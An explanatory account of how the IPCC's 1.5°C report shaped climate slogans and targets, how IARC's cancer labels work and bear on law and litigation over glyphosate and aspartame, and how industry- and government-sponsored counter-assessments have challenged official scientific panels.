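When Britain passed the Climate Change Act in 2008, the usual international goal was to keep warming below 2°C, and governments formally adopted that limit in Cancún in 2010. Small island states wanted 1.5°C, since some of them could lose much of their land to the sea at 2°C. Before the Paris conference, IPCC authors held meetings with negotiators to answer their questions, which helped the islands' case. According to Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* (2018), the UN report from these meetings warned in May 2015 that 2°C was not a "guardrail up to which all would be safe". It advised governments to push the limit as low as possible, though it said the science on 1.5°C was less robust.

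In Paris that December, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. They also invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and how emissions would have to change to limit warming to that level. The vulnerable states had won only a promise to try, and they hoped a scientific report would make it harder to ignore. "Don't forget, it was our persistence that got the 1.5 report," Ronny Jumeau, who negotiated for Seychelles in Paris, said in Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science*.

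Piers Forster, later one of the report's authors, wrote that climate scientists had been "caught napping" by governments' request for it, because they thought limiting warming even to 2°C was nearly impossible and had spent their time studying hotter worlds. Lidskog and Sundqvist point out in *Political Context* that few studies existed on how to reach 1.5°C. Many more appeared after the request. The report therefore did not lead governments to adopt the 1.5°C goal, which they had chosen before the IPCC assessed it.

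### What half a degree changes

The IPCC published the special report on 8 October 2018, after a week-long approval meeting in Incheon, South Korea. Its Summary for Policymakers, by Allen, Babiker and colleagues, compares the 1.5°C and 2°C limits.

| | At 1.5°C | At 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Further decline of coral reefs | 70–90% | More than 99% |
| Arctic summers without sea ice | About one a century | At least one a decade |
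| Insect species losing over half their range | 6% | 18% |
| Plant species losing over half their range | 8% | 16% |
| Sea level rise by 2100 | 0.26–0.77 m | About 0.1 m more |
| Cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2030, from 2010 | About 45% | About 25% |
| Year of net-zero carbon dioxide | Around 2050 | Around 2070 |

Net zero means people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they still emit. The authors had very high confidence in the figure for reefs at 2°C but only medium confidence in those for species and sea level. None of the comparisons shows the climate suddenly collapsing above 1.5°C.

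The two emission figures at the bottom of the table became slogans. They came from scenarios produced by computer models, which are used to find ways to run the world's economy within a temperature limit. The 45% is a typical cut in the scenarios that exceed 1.5°C slightly or not at all, and the middle half of those scenarios had cuts of between 40% and 60%. Even these scenarios give only a one-in-two to two-in-three chance of staying below the limit. Of the 90 scenarios the IPCC classed as compatible with 1.5°C, only nine stayed below it for the whole century. The others overshot, most of them slightly, and came back down by removing carbon dioxide from the air.

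### How 2030 became a deadline

On the day of publication, The Guardian reported that the world had only a dozen years to keep warming to 1.5°C, under the stronger headline "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN" (Watts, 2018). Other outlets reported that the world had "barely 10 years". The IPCC had encouraged some of this coverage with a launch-day tweet quoting a co-chair who called the years to 2030 critical.

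The IPCC had written that warming was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at its current rate. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, trace the slogan to the near end of that range, which was 12 to 34 years from 2018. The arithmetic is simple:

years left = (1.5 − warming so far) ÷ warming per year

With warming of 1.0°C so far and 0.02°C more each year, the world would reach 1.5°C in 25 years. In *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric* (Allen, 2019), Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist who was responsible for this part of the report, showed that the figure falls to 12 years if warming had already reached 1.2°C and was adding 0.025°C a year, which was possible but faster than the best estimate.

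Allen thought people misread the slogan in two ways. Some took it to mean that catastrophe would begin in 2030. He replied that another quarter of a degree would not feel like Armageddon to most of the striking teenagers, and asked what they would think when the catastrophe didn't come. Others took it to mean that governments had 12 years to act.

The second misreading is the more dangerous one, as the IPCC's carbon budget shows. Warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide ever emitted, so a temperature limit implies a limit on what people can still emit. The IPCC put this at about 580 billion tonnes from the start of 2018 for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. The world was emitting 42 billion tonnes a year, which would use up the budget in just under 14 years. If emissions instead fell in a straight line to zero, they would average half that rate, and the budget would last until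 the mid-2040s:

580 ÷ (½ × 42) ≈ 28 years

If governments did nothing for 12 years, the world would emit 504 billion of the 580 billion tonnes in the budget, and emissions would then have to fall to zero in less than four years. Uncertainty about the climate's response alone could shift the budget by 400 billion tonnes either way, so no countdown based on it could be exact.

### What the report gave the protesters

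The school strikes and Extinction Rebellion both originated before the IPCC report was published, although Asayama and colleagues wrote that the "12 years" headlines had sparked calls for radical action that included them. Greta Thunberg, a Swedish schoolgirl, began her strike outside parliament in August 2018, about seven weeks before publication. Extinction Rebellion, a British civil disobedience group, held its public launch in London on 31 October, but its founders had been planning it since the spring. It demanded net zero by 2025, 25 years earlier than in the IPCC's pathways.

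The strikes grew large only after the report came out. More than 1.6 million people took part worldwide in March 2019. Researchers approached over 10,000 of them in 13 European cities and received 1,905 replies. Wahlström, Kocyba and colleagues analysed the replies in *Protest for a future*. About 38% of the school students had never demonstrated before. Some 45% said Thunberg had been a factor in their decision to join, and friends mattered more to the students than to the adults. In Stockholm, most of the protesters were already engaged with climate change, according to Uppsala University's *New report reveals who the climate strikers are* (2019).

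These answers suggest that Thunberg and school friends brought many people onto the streets. They don't rule out an indirect effect of the IPCC report, because Thunberg used it often. At Davos in January 2019 she cited the IPCC for the claim that the world was less than 12 years from being unable to undo its mistakes, which was the misreading Allen objected to. That September she gave the US Congress the report in place of written testimony. Interviews with more than 30 youth activists from several countries showed that IPCC science was central to their activities (O'Neill and Pidcock, 2021, *Introducing the Topical Collection*).

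American campaigners borrowed from the report most directly. The Sunrise Movement, a youth group, took up the "12 years" slogan and campaigned for a Green New Deal, a programme of public investment to end emissions. The resolution that Democrats introduced in Congress in February 2019 cites the report and calls for global emissions to be cut by 40 to 60% from 2010 levels by 2030 and to reach net zero by 2050. These figures come from the IPCC, although it gave the 40 to 60% range for carbon dioxide and the resolution applies it to all greenhouse gases.

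In September 2019, the strikers explicitly invited adults to join them, and organisers counted 7.6 million participants in 185 countries. *Protest for a future II*, by de Moor, Uba and colleagues, found that Thunberg had less influence on people's decision to take part than in March. The IPCC report cannot explain why participation grew between March and September, because it was already available in March. It most likely gave existing movements a date and an authority to cite. Pearce and Lindemer, in *Communications*, consider the spread of "12 years" arguably one of the greatest political impacts of any IPCC report, although the phrase does not appear in the summary that governments approved.

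### A quarrel over one verb

The report's first official test came at the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, in December 2018, where most countries wanted to "welcome" it. Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. The State Department said that welcoming the report would mean endorsing it, which it had already refused to do when it approved the summary in Incheon. Supporters of "welcome" replied that governments had commissioned the report themselves, as Asia Pacific Report's *Nations close ranks to stop big four oil producers watering down UN* (2018) recounts.

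Saudi Arabia also complained of gaps in the research, including on the cost of holding warming to 1.5°C. The complaint about cost was fair. The IPCC wrote in the summary that there were few studies of the total cost and that it had not assessed them, so ministers had no figure comparable to Stern's 1%. But a government that objected only to this gap could have welcomed the other findings.

The final decision welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to use it, according to Eco-Business' *COP24 key outcomes agreed at the UN climate talks in Katowice*. Jumeau had complained during the conference that people were negotiating as if the report had never come out. The wording turned out to matter little, since three years later in Glasgow, governments including Saudi Arabia and the United States adopted a decision that included the 45% cut by 2030 and net zero around mid-century.

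An earlier draft of that decision had linked the 45% to limiting warming to 1.5°C "by 2100". Allen (2021), in *"1.5 °C by 2100" in the draft decision text*, objected to the phrase and was concerned to hear that delegates had been told the report supported it. The phrase would have allowed temperatures to exceed the limit for decades, whereas the 45% came from pathways that barely exceed it. The final text left out "by 2100".

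### Britain's net-zero law and the targets that followed

In 2016 Britain's government accepted that it would eventually have to put net zero into law, but its Committee on Climate Change advised that it was too early to set a date. In April 2018 ministers promised to ask the committee again once the IPCC had reported. They did so on 15 October, a week after the report was published. On 2 May 2019 the committee recommended net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, and the new target became law on 27 June.

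The committee used the IPCC's pathways to form its advice on what Britain should contribute. It also estimated that net zero would cost 1 to 2% of national output in 2050, the same as its 2008 estimate for an 80% cut, because clean technology had become cheaper. That made the tougher target easier for the Treasury to accept. The government moved quickly partly for political reasons. Extinction Rebellion had blocked parts of central London in April, the Commons had declared a climate emergency the day before the advice came out, and Theresa May wanted an achievement before she stepped down as prime minister. Without the report, Britain would probably still have adopted a net-zero target, but later and perhaps with a different date.

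New Zealand's law of November 2019 required a cut of 24 to 47% in methane from farm animals and waste by 2050. Officials took this range from the IPCC's pathways for agricultural methane. Few other national targets can be traced so clearly to a particular passage of an assessment.

The idea of net zero predated the IPCC report. The Paris Agreement had already called for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century, and Sweden had legislated in 2017 for net zero by 2045. The IPCC's contribution was to link 1.5°C with reaching net zero around 2050. European Union leaders adopted that date in December 2019, and Japan and South Korea followed in 2020. China and India accepted the concept but chose later dates, 2060 and 2070. A global average does not determine when any one country should reach zero, and India argued that rich countries should get there first.

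Net-zero targets covered about a sixth of the world economy in mid-2019 and about nine-tenths by the end of 2021. Much of that growth came after China announced its target in September 2020 and Joe Biden was elected that November. Governments were also watching each other and the falling price of solar power, so the report's effect is hard to isolate.

### Fatalism, backlash and a limit out of reach

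Asayama and colleagues feared that climate science would lose credibility when a deadline passed without an obvious disaster. They also expected a deadline to alienate people who were not already worried, and to help anyone who wanted emergency powers or a quick fix such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. They urged the IPCC to challenge the slogan openly. Individual scientists did, but the IPCC issued no clarification. To do so, it would have had to contradict campaigners who were citing it as an authority, after years of defending itself against people who rejected its findings.

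Some mockery came at once. The Weekly Sift's *The Media is Failing Us on Climate Change* (2018) quotes the conservative magazine National Review, which accused campaigners of predicting doom and then changing the deadline when it failed to arrive. A larger backlash came later and targeted climate policy. In 2021 the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British group known for doubting climate science, relaunched itself as Net Zero Watch, and now concentrates on the costs of climate policy. Pearce and Lindemer see this as part of a general shift from opposing the science to opposing the solutions. The IPCC can help less in the argument over solutions because it does not recommend policies.

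The evidence on fatalism is mixed. Allen described a colleague's 11-year-old who came home in tears after being told that civilisation might not last long enough for her to have children. But most of the September 2019 protesters felt worried, frustrated and angry, and few felt hopeless, although hope that policy could solve environmental problems had declined since March. Surveys of protesters would also miss anyone who had despaired and stayed at home.

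A vaguer message has drawbacks too. Asayama and colleagues conceded that temperatures and carbon budgets convey little urgency to non-experts. In 2022 the IPCC reported that emissions had to peak before 2025 at the latest to keep 1.5°C within reach. That date never became a slogan, and a 2025 study, *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas*, found that neither group realised how soon emissions had to peak.

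Other critics thought 1.5°C was already unattainable in 2018, when countries' pledges put the world on course to pass it. If they were right, the report gave governments a target they could not meet. The best reply is that the limit was useful even if the world missed it, because the harm increases with each tenth of a degree. If governments aim for 1.5°C and warming reaches 1.8°C, the result is better than if they aim for 2°C and it reaches 2.3°C. This holds only if governments keep trying after they miss the limit, and a slogan about a final deadline gives them an excuse to stop.

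### Warming and pledges in 2026

The calendar year 2024 was the first to average more than 1.5°C above the late nineteenth century, at about 1.55°C, and 2025 was slightly cooler. The IPCC's limit refers to long-term warming, excluding natural swings such as El Niño. By that measure the world had warmed by about 1.4°C by 2025 and was warming by roughly a quarter of a degree a decade, which would bring it to 1.5°C around 2030. The Guardian's dozen years now looks like a better forecast of when the world would reach the limit than Allen's best estimate of about 2040, though he was right that the danger would not suddenly jump in 2030.

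Emissions have not followed the pathway. Fossil carbon dioxide emissions in 2025 were more than a tenth higher than in 2010, with five years left to achieve a 45% cut. The UN's 2025 review of national pledges estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if countries kept them all, and by 2.8°C under existing policies.

Well over 100 countries still have some kind of net-zero target, but the United States has abandoned its goal for 2050, and Britain's Conservatives promise to do the same. In October 2025, New Zealand's government announced that it would lower its methane target to a cut of 14 to 24%. The previous range, which an earlier government took from the IPCC, started at 24%.

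## Classifying hazards: the cancer agency IARC and its labels

Since the early 1970s, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), a research body of the World Health Organization (WHO) in Lyon, has reviewed whether particular substances, jobs and habits can cause cancer. Each review places its subject in a group with a short label. The groups rank the strength of the evidence, but many readers think they rank how dangerous something is.

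A cancer hazard is anything that can cause cancer under some conditions. The risk is the probability that it will do so at the exposures people have. IARC's groups do not reflect this probability. IARC used "risks" in the title of its series until 2019, when it changed the word to "hazards".

### How an agent gets its label

About every five years, an advisory group recommends agents for review from nominations by scientists, government agencies and the public. Under the rules in IARC (2019), the staff then choose agents that people are exposed to and that scientists have studied enough to judge. IARC therefore seldom reviews agents that nobody suspects of causing cancer, which is one reason it rarely clears a substance.

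For each volume, IARC recruits a new working group, mostly scientists who have published on the agents under review. Candidates declare their financial interests and any public statements on the subject, and IARC posts the names and interests about two months before the meeting. A scientist with a conflict of interest but indispensable knowledge can attend as an "invited specialist", who takes part in the discussion but not the verdict. Industry can send observers. The North American Meat Institute had one at the 2015 meeting on meat, according to *Carcinogenicity of consumption of red and processed meat*, the working group's published summary. IARC lets specialists decide unless it finds a conflict, unlike Terry, who in 1964 let most specialists on smoking advise his committee but not join it.

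The members meet for about eight days. Subgroups first judge three kinds of evidence separately. Human studies provide "sufficient" evidence if the members can rule out chance, bias and other causes with reasonable confidence. The evidence is "limited" if a causal link is credible but the members can't rule out those other explanations. Animal evidence is usually sufficient if the agent causes tumours in two species, or in two independent studies of one species. Mechanistic evidence concerns how the agent acts in the body, for example whether it damages DNA. The whole group then combines the three, aiming for consensus.

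| Group | Label | Usual basis | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient human evidence | Tobacco smoke, processed meat |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | At least two of: limited human evidence, sufficient animal evidence, strong mechanistic evidence | Red meat, glyphosate |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Only one of those | Aspartame |
| 3 | Not classifiable | None of those, or animal tumours that arise in a way that does not occur in people | Saccharin |

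For Group 2A, at least one of the findings must come from people or human cells. The terms "probably" and "possibly" have no numerical meaning. Group 3 often means that nobody knows whether the agent causes cancer. Until 2019, IARC also had a Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic", which contained one chemical out of about a thousand agents evaluated.

### Processed meat and tobacco

In October 2015, 22 scientists from ten countries put processed meat in Group 1, because it causes bowel cancer, and red meat in Group 2A. Good Food (2015) reported that a majority of the group, but not all, reached the conclusion on processed meat. Australia's agriculture minister called the report "a farce", and the Meat Institute said that IARC had "tortured the data", according to Medical Xpress (2015).

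The size of the danger appears in WHO's *Cancer* (2015), a set of questions and answers published with the finding. An analysis of ten studies estimated that each 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily, about one hot dog, raises the risk of bowel cancer by 18%. That is a relative increase, so its effect depends on how common the disease is:

lifetime risk with 50 g a day = lifetime risk without it × 1.18

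Suppose that 4% of people would otherwise get bowel cancer at some point, which is close to the current American rate. Eating a hot dog every day would raise that risk to 4% × 1.18 = 4.72%, or about 47 people in 1,000 instead of 40. The seven extra cases are a slight overestimate, because the American rate already includes people who eat processed meat.

IARC puts both tobacco and processed meat in Group 1 because the evidence that they cause cancer is convincing. WHO cited estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year from diets high in processed meat and about a million from tobacco. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer about twentyfold, according to *WHO report says eating processed meat is carcinogenic*, from Harvard's Nutrition Source. If 10 in 1,000 non-smokers get the disease, about 200 in 1,000 smokers would, or 190 more, though the real number is lower because many smokers die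 of something else first.

Kurt Straif, who ran IARC's programme, said that the risk to an individual from processed meat was small but mattered for public health because so many people eat it, ecancer reported. In an IARC interview, the programme's head compared the risk to that of lung cancer from passive smoking. The finding gave governments little new to do, since WHO had already advised people in 2002 to moderate their consumption of processed meat.

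### Laws that depend on a label

California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, gives IARC's labels direct legal force. The state must keep a list of chemicals known to cause cancer, including those IARC has identified. Under the state's rules, these are the chemicals in Group 1 and those in Groups 2A and 2B for which the animal evidence is sufficient. Officials add them without reassessing the science.

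Starting a year after the listing, businesses with ten or more employees must warn people before exposing them to the chemical. They are exempt if they can show that the exposure would cause no more than one extra cancer per 100,000 people over a lifetime. The law therefore takes account of risk only after the listing, and businesses must prove that the risk is low.

In March 2015 IARC put glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup, in Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic to humans". California added it to its list of carcinogens in 2017, which would have made cancer warnings compulsory. Monsanto and farm groups sued, and a federal judge blocked the requirement in early 2018, before it took effect. An appeals court upheld that decision in 2023, reasoning that the state can make companies repeat plain, uncontroversial facts, but that the danger of glyphosate was in dispute. Even when a law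 lets officials act on IARC's classification without judging the science themselves, a court can still block the warnings if other scientific bodies disagree with IARC.

The European Union has a similar rule but relies on a different assessor, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). EU pesticide law generally forbids approving a substance that the EU itself has classified, on ECHA's advice, as a known or presumed human carcinogen. ECHA concluded in 2017 and again in 2022 that glyphosate did not meet the criteria for this classification, and in 2023 the EU approved it for another ten years.

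In the United States, EPA assesses each pesticide itself, and an IARC classification does not oblige it to act. EPA commissioned several reports on glyphosate after IARC's 2015 finding, which probably prompted some of them, but it kept its view that the chemical was not likely to cause cancer. It lists regulators in Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and the EU that reached conclusions consistent with its own.

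### Why the assessors disagreed about glyphosate

IARC's group found limited evidence that glyphosate causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, in people. It found sufficient evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in animals, and strong evidence that it damages DNA and causes oxidative stress, a chemical imbalance that harms cells. Under IARC's 2019 rules, limited evidence in people plus either of the other two findings is enough for Group 2A. To dispute that classification, critics who reject the rodent studies would therefore also have to refute the evidence on DNA damage and oxidative stress.

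ECHA also disagreed with IARC, even though both classify hazards without regard to exposure. The usual explanation, that IARC judges hazard and regulators judge risk, therefore can't fully account for the disagreement.

The assessors also relied on different studies. In *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions* (2019), the agricultural economist Charles Benbrook compared how the two agencies judged damage to DNA. IARC used published research and gave weight to tests of the complete weedkiller, which contains other ingredients, while EPA relied heavily on tests of pure glyphosate, many commissioned by manufacturers. EPA concentrated on the small amounts people eat in food. IARC also considered workers who spray the product and can absorb far more. An editorial in the journal that published the paper, quoted in FERN's *Untangling the cancer risks of glyphosate*,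 concluded that "both scenarios are relevant."

Benbrook has been a paid expert witness for people suing Monsanto, but anyone can check which studies each agency cited. His comparison explains why the agencies disagreed but doesn't show which was right. If the complete product is more harmful than pure glyphosate, EPA may be right about residues on bread while a farm worker still has reason to worry.

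The human evidence has changed since IARC's meeting. In 2018 the Agricultural Health Study, which follows more than 50,000 American pesticide users, reported no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. In *Who's Afraid of Roundup?*, Kabat (2019), a critic of IARC, cites Reuters' finding that the working group's chairman knew of unpublished results from this study that showed no link. IARC answered that its groups use only publicly available evidence. That rule stops companies from influencing a verdict with studies nobody else can read, but in this case it also kept out relevant data from government scientists.

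In June 2022 a federal appeals court threw out the health part of EPA's interim decision on glyphosate after finding the cancer analysis flawed, according to AgWeb's *EPA*. EPA then withdrew the decision and promised to "revisit and better explain" its evaluation, as Michigan Farm Bureau (2022) reported. Four years later EPA (2026) was still collecting studies for an updated health assessment, with comments due by 24 September 2026.

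### Roundup in court

Several thousand Americans with non-Hodgkin lymphoma had sued Monsanto by the end of 2017, and 42,000 had by November 2019. Plaintiffs won the first three trials. Some of these people would probably have sued without IARC, since studies of farmers had already raised suspicions. But EPA had sided with Monsanto since 1991, and IARC gave the plaintiffs' lawyers an official body to cite against it. Lawsuits on this scale would have been unlikely without IARC's 2015 label. However, juries also saw internal company documents, and Monsanto had sponsored scientific reviews in its own defence.

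John Durnell, who had used Roundup for about 20 years, won more than $1 million from a Missouri jury because the label carried no cancer warning. Monsanto, which the German company Bayer had bought in 2018, took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court. Federal law forbids states from imposing pesticide labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, decided on 25 June 2026, seven justices held that this law barred Durnell's claim. They reasoned that Monsanto had to use the label EPA had approved, so a state jury could not punish the company for using it. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, replied that federal law itself requires adequate warnings, so Missouri was demanding nothing extra.

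The justices decided that EPA's judgement determines what goes on the label, so an IARC finding can now change the label only by persuading EPA. They did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer. States can still ban a pesticide outright. In a law firm's analysis, *Unpacking the Consequences of the Decision in Monsanto Company v. Durnell*, Aidala, Burchi and Hansen (2026) expect that claims about defective design, fraud or broken warranties may continue. In October a Missouri jury rejected a case that included design and fraud claims.

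On 20 November 2026 a Missouri judge approved a settlement under which Bayer will pay up to $7.25 billion over about two decades. Average payments will range from $10,000 to $165,000, and Bayer had already set aside $16 billion for Roundup cases (Lieb 2026, *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer over claims Roundup weed killer*). About 200,000 people have made claims, many of them home gardeners. Bayer has taken glyphosate out of the Roundup it sells to American households, though no regulator had ordered it to. IARC's label affected the company more through the cost of lawsuits than through any agency that assessed the chemical.

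### Aspartame, July 2023

In May 2016, 14 months after IARC's classification, a joint panel of WHO and the UN's food agency concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer through food, so WHO seemed to be contradicting itself. For the sweetener aspartame, WHO arranged for IARC and JECFA, a joint committee on food additives, to publish their findings together. IARC put aspartame in Group 2B on limited evidence of a link with liver cancer. JECFA kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

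The joint press release, IARC's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023), put the limit in terms of diet drinks. For an adult weighing 70 kg, it works out as

40 × 70 = 2,800 mg a day.

A can contains 200 or 300 mg, so that person would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed the limit, assuming no aspartame from other food. The release explained both the hazard and the dose, but Reuters had reported the coming label two weeks earlier, so many people heard "possibly carcinogenic" without the dose information.

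IARC and JECFA disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. JECFA called the evidence of a link with cancer in people "not convincing", and according to the release, Group 2B is generally for evidence that is "limited, but not convincing". Aspartame did not meet California's test for automatic listing because the animal evidence was only limited.

### What critics want changed

Kabat objects that IARC counts any sign that an agent might cause cancer, even if it is irrelevant to the amounts people encounter. IARC replies that low exposures can still matter if they are widespread, and that in many populations nobody has measured exposure. Under its rules, a hazard finding should lead to action, either directly or through a risk assessment. IARC's defence is good for a little-studied industrial chemical, because waiting for exposure data could leave workers unprotected for years. It is weaker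 for processed meat, because researchers already had an estimate of the risk per portion.

Critics also complain that working groups include scientists who judge research they helped to produce. IARC answers that decades of experience show the value of specialists, and that the overwhelming majority judge the evidence objectively. This won't persuade a company that distrusts those experts, because IARC is assessing its own people. But the whole group adopts each evaluation, and outsiders would need time to learn the subject, as the 1964 smoking committee did.

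IARC's labels would be easier to defend if the agency published a risk estimate beside them whenever human studies allowed one. Its rules already permit a working group to estimate how risk changes with exposure within the range of the data. The group may not extrapolate to lower doses or from animals to people, so many chemicals would have no estimate.

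## Responding to rival panels and industry-sponsored reviews

Within months of IARC's 2015 finding on glyphosate, Monsanto was paying for 16 experts to review the same evidence. A counter-assessment is a review organised to dispute or displace the findings of an established assessment. Some are honest, and critics of official panels have found real mistakes. But a counter-assessment can serve its sponsor without proving the original assessment wrong. Under many laws, a product stays on sale until someone shows that it does harm, so a sponsor who wants no change needs only to raise enough doubt to make officials wait.

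Sponsors typically pay for research into other explanations, recruit critics with good credentials, make the result look like an official report and ask governments to wait for more evidence. American cigarette companies were using most of these methods by 1954.

### The Tobacco Industry Research Committee

In December 1953, soon after newspapers reported that cigarette tar caused tumours on the skin of mice, the heads of the big cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, which advised them to put the word "research" in the name of their new committee to make its statements more believable. On 4 January 1954 they announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in advertisements in more than 400 newspapers.

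The scientific director of the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, Clarence Cook Little, was a geneticist who had run the organisation that became the American Cancer Society. The committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, spent about $300 million over four decades. Much of this went to respectable laboratories for work on how cancer develops, rather than on whether cigarettes cause it. Cummings and colleagues surveyed the funded scientists for *What Scientists Funded by the Tobacco Industry Believe about the Hazards of Cigarette Smoking* (1991), and most said that smoking causes serious and often fatal diseases. The companies could still cite the research as a sign that the harm from smoking was an open question.

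The tobacco industry was more candid in its internal records. In 1958, three scientists from the British industry toured American laboratories and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. A Brown & Williamson executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". A 1972 Tobacco Institute memo described a "holding strategy" the industry had followed for nearly 20 years, including "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

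Judge Gladys Kessler drew on such documents in *United States v. Philip Morris USA* (2006) when she found that the companies had defrauded the public for half a century. She also found that company lawyers had chosen some of the research council's projects, partly to support scientists who might testify for the industry. An appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009. The documents are good evidence of what the companies intended, but the number of smokers the companies persuaded is much harder to establish, because smokers had their own reasons to hope the science was wrong.

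### The attack on an IPCC chapter

The IPCC's 1995 finding of a "discernible human influence" on the climate relied heavily on one chapter, whose lead author was Benjamin Santer of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. After governments approved the report's summary in Madrid that November, Santer revised the chapter in response to review comments. He also removed its closing summary, because the other chapters had none.

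The Global Climate Coalition, which represented oil, coal and car companies, circulated a paper accusing the IPCC of "scientific cleansing". On 12 June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz wrote in the Wall Street Journal that he had never seen "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". He quoted sentences that had disappeared, including the statement that no study had clearly attributed the observed changes to greenhouse gases. Seitz had been president of the National Academy of Sciences and later advised the cigarette maker R. J. Reynolds on medical research. He was not a climate scientist and had not been in Madrid.

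Santer and 40 colleagues replied that the reviewers' comments had called for the changes and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. Edwards and Schneider (2001), in *Self-Governance and Peer Review in Science-for-Policy*, found that the IPCC had followed its rules, but that the rules were vague about changes made so late. (Stephen Schneider was an IPCC author.) Seitz therefore raised a fair question about procedure, but he offered no evidence of deception. The IPCC revised its procedures in 1999 and introduced review editors.

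The coalition's own advisers had privately reached much the same view as the IPCC. In a 1995 draft for its members, they wrote that the basic science of the greenhouse effect "cannot be denied" and that the sceptics' theories were unconvincing. The coalition cut the passage on the sceptics before distributing the document. Its campaign failed in the short run, because most ministers endorsed the IPCC's assessment in Geneva a month after Seitz's article.

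### A panel with almost the same name

Critics of the IPCC produced their own full reports. The physicist Fred Singer founded the Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change (NIPCC), and the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank in Chicago, published its work. *Climate Change Reconsidered*, the 2009 report, was more than 800 pages long. A later volume on physical science came out on 17 September 2013, ten days before the IPCC's, and included its own Summary for Policymakers.

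The reports of the Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change (NIPCC) cited real papers, and people outside the field could easily mistake them for the IPCC's. But no government had nominated their authors or approved their text. In 2013 the Heartland Institute announced that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had published a translation, and presented this as evidence that the academy supported the NIPCC's work. The academy replied that the claim was false and that it had not endorsed the work.

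American officials could disregard rival reports as long as they trusted the official ones. In 2022 the EPA rejected petitions against its finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, because it gave the major assessments more weight than dissenting views.

### Monsanto's glyphosate panels

Monsanto began preparing for IARC's verdict before the working group met. In February 2015 one of its scientists, William Heydens, suggested in an email that the company could save money on a planned paper by writing it in-house and having outside experts "just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that Monsanto had handled a well-known review from 2000 the same way.

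After the verdict, Monsanto hired the consulting firm Intertek to assemble four expert panels. Twelve of their 16 members had worked for Monsanto as consultants or employees. The panels concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer, and *Critical Reviews in Toxicology* published their five papers in September 2016 as an independent review. The papers stated that no Monsanto employee had reviewed the manuscripts before submission. Emails released in the Roundup lawsuits later showed that Heydens had edited drafts and that Monsanto had paid at least one panel member directly.

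In 2018 the journal published corrected declarations and an expression of concern, saying the authors had not adequately explained the omissions, but it did not retract the papers. In late 2025 another journal, *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*, retracted the 2000 review because Monsanto had an undisclosed part in writing it and because it relied on the company's unpublished studies. Regulators and other scientists had been citing the review for 25 years.

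Readers could not learn from these papers whether experts independent of Monsanto agreed with the company, though none of this proves that glyphosate causes cancer.

### The Energy Department's five authors

In 2025 the US government itself sponsored a counter-assessment. Energy Secretary Chris Wright recruited five authors, named in Climate Etc.'s *New Climate Assessment Report from US DOE* (2025): the atmospheric scientists John Christy and Roy Spencer, the climatologist Judith Curry, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick. All were known critics of mainstream climate science or policy. They worked for several months without public meetings, and the department published their 141-page report on 29 July.

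*A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate* accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that the harm was smaller than most assessments suggest. According to the Department of Energy, the report found no support in American records for claims that hurricanes, tornadoes, floods and droughts had become more frequent or intense. It also concluded that aggressive emission cuts could do more harm than good, and that American policies would have an "undetectably small" direct effect on the climate.

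In *Some Thoughts on Our DOE Report Regarding CO2 Impacts*, Spencer (2025) called the group a "Red Team" and wrote that the other side had been making its case since the late 1980s. He promised that the group would answer serious comments and correct its mistakes. This is a reasonable defence of a one-sided report if readers know it is one-sided and officials wait for the replies. But Wright described the group as a diverse team of independent experts, and on the day the report came out, EPA used it to help justify a proposal to withdraw the agency's endangerment finding.

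| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump orders EPA to advise on the endangerment finding |
| 19 February 2025 | EPA's head recommends reconsidering it |
| 29 July 2025 | The working group's report and EPA's proposal both come out |
| 12 August 2025 | Two environmental groups sue |
| 17 September 2025 | A judge rejects the department's main defence; the National Academies publish their reply |
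| 30 January 2026 | The court rules that the group broke the law |
| 12 February 2026 | EPA withdraws the finding on legal grounds |
| 5 October 2026 | An appeals court refuses to suspend the withdrawal |

### What the emails showed

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires outside groups that advise the government to meet in public, open their records and have a fair balance of views. The Department of Energy argued that the group's five members had only exchanged facts and information. Judge William Young, a Reagan appointee, replied that no reasonable jury could read the report as anything but advice, according to E&E News' *DOE climate report could create problems for EPA*. In his final judgment he declared the group subject to the act. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program lists violations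 of all three requirements.

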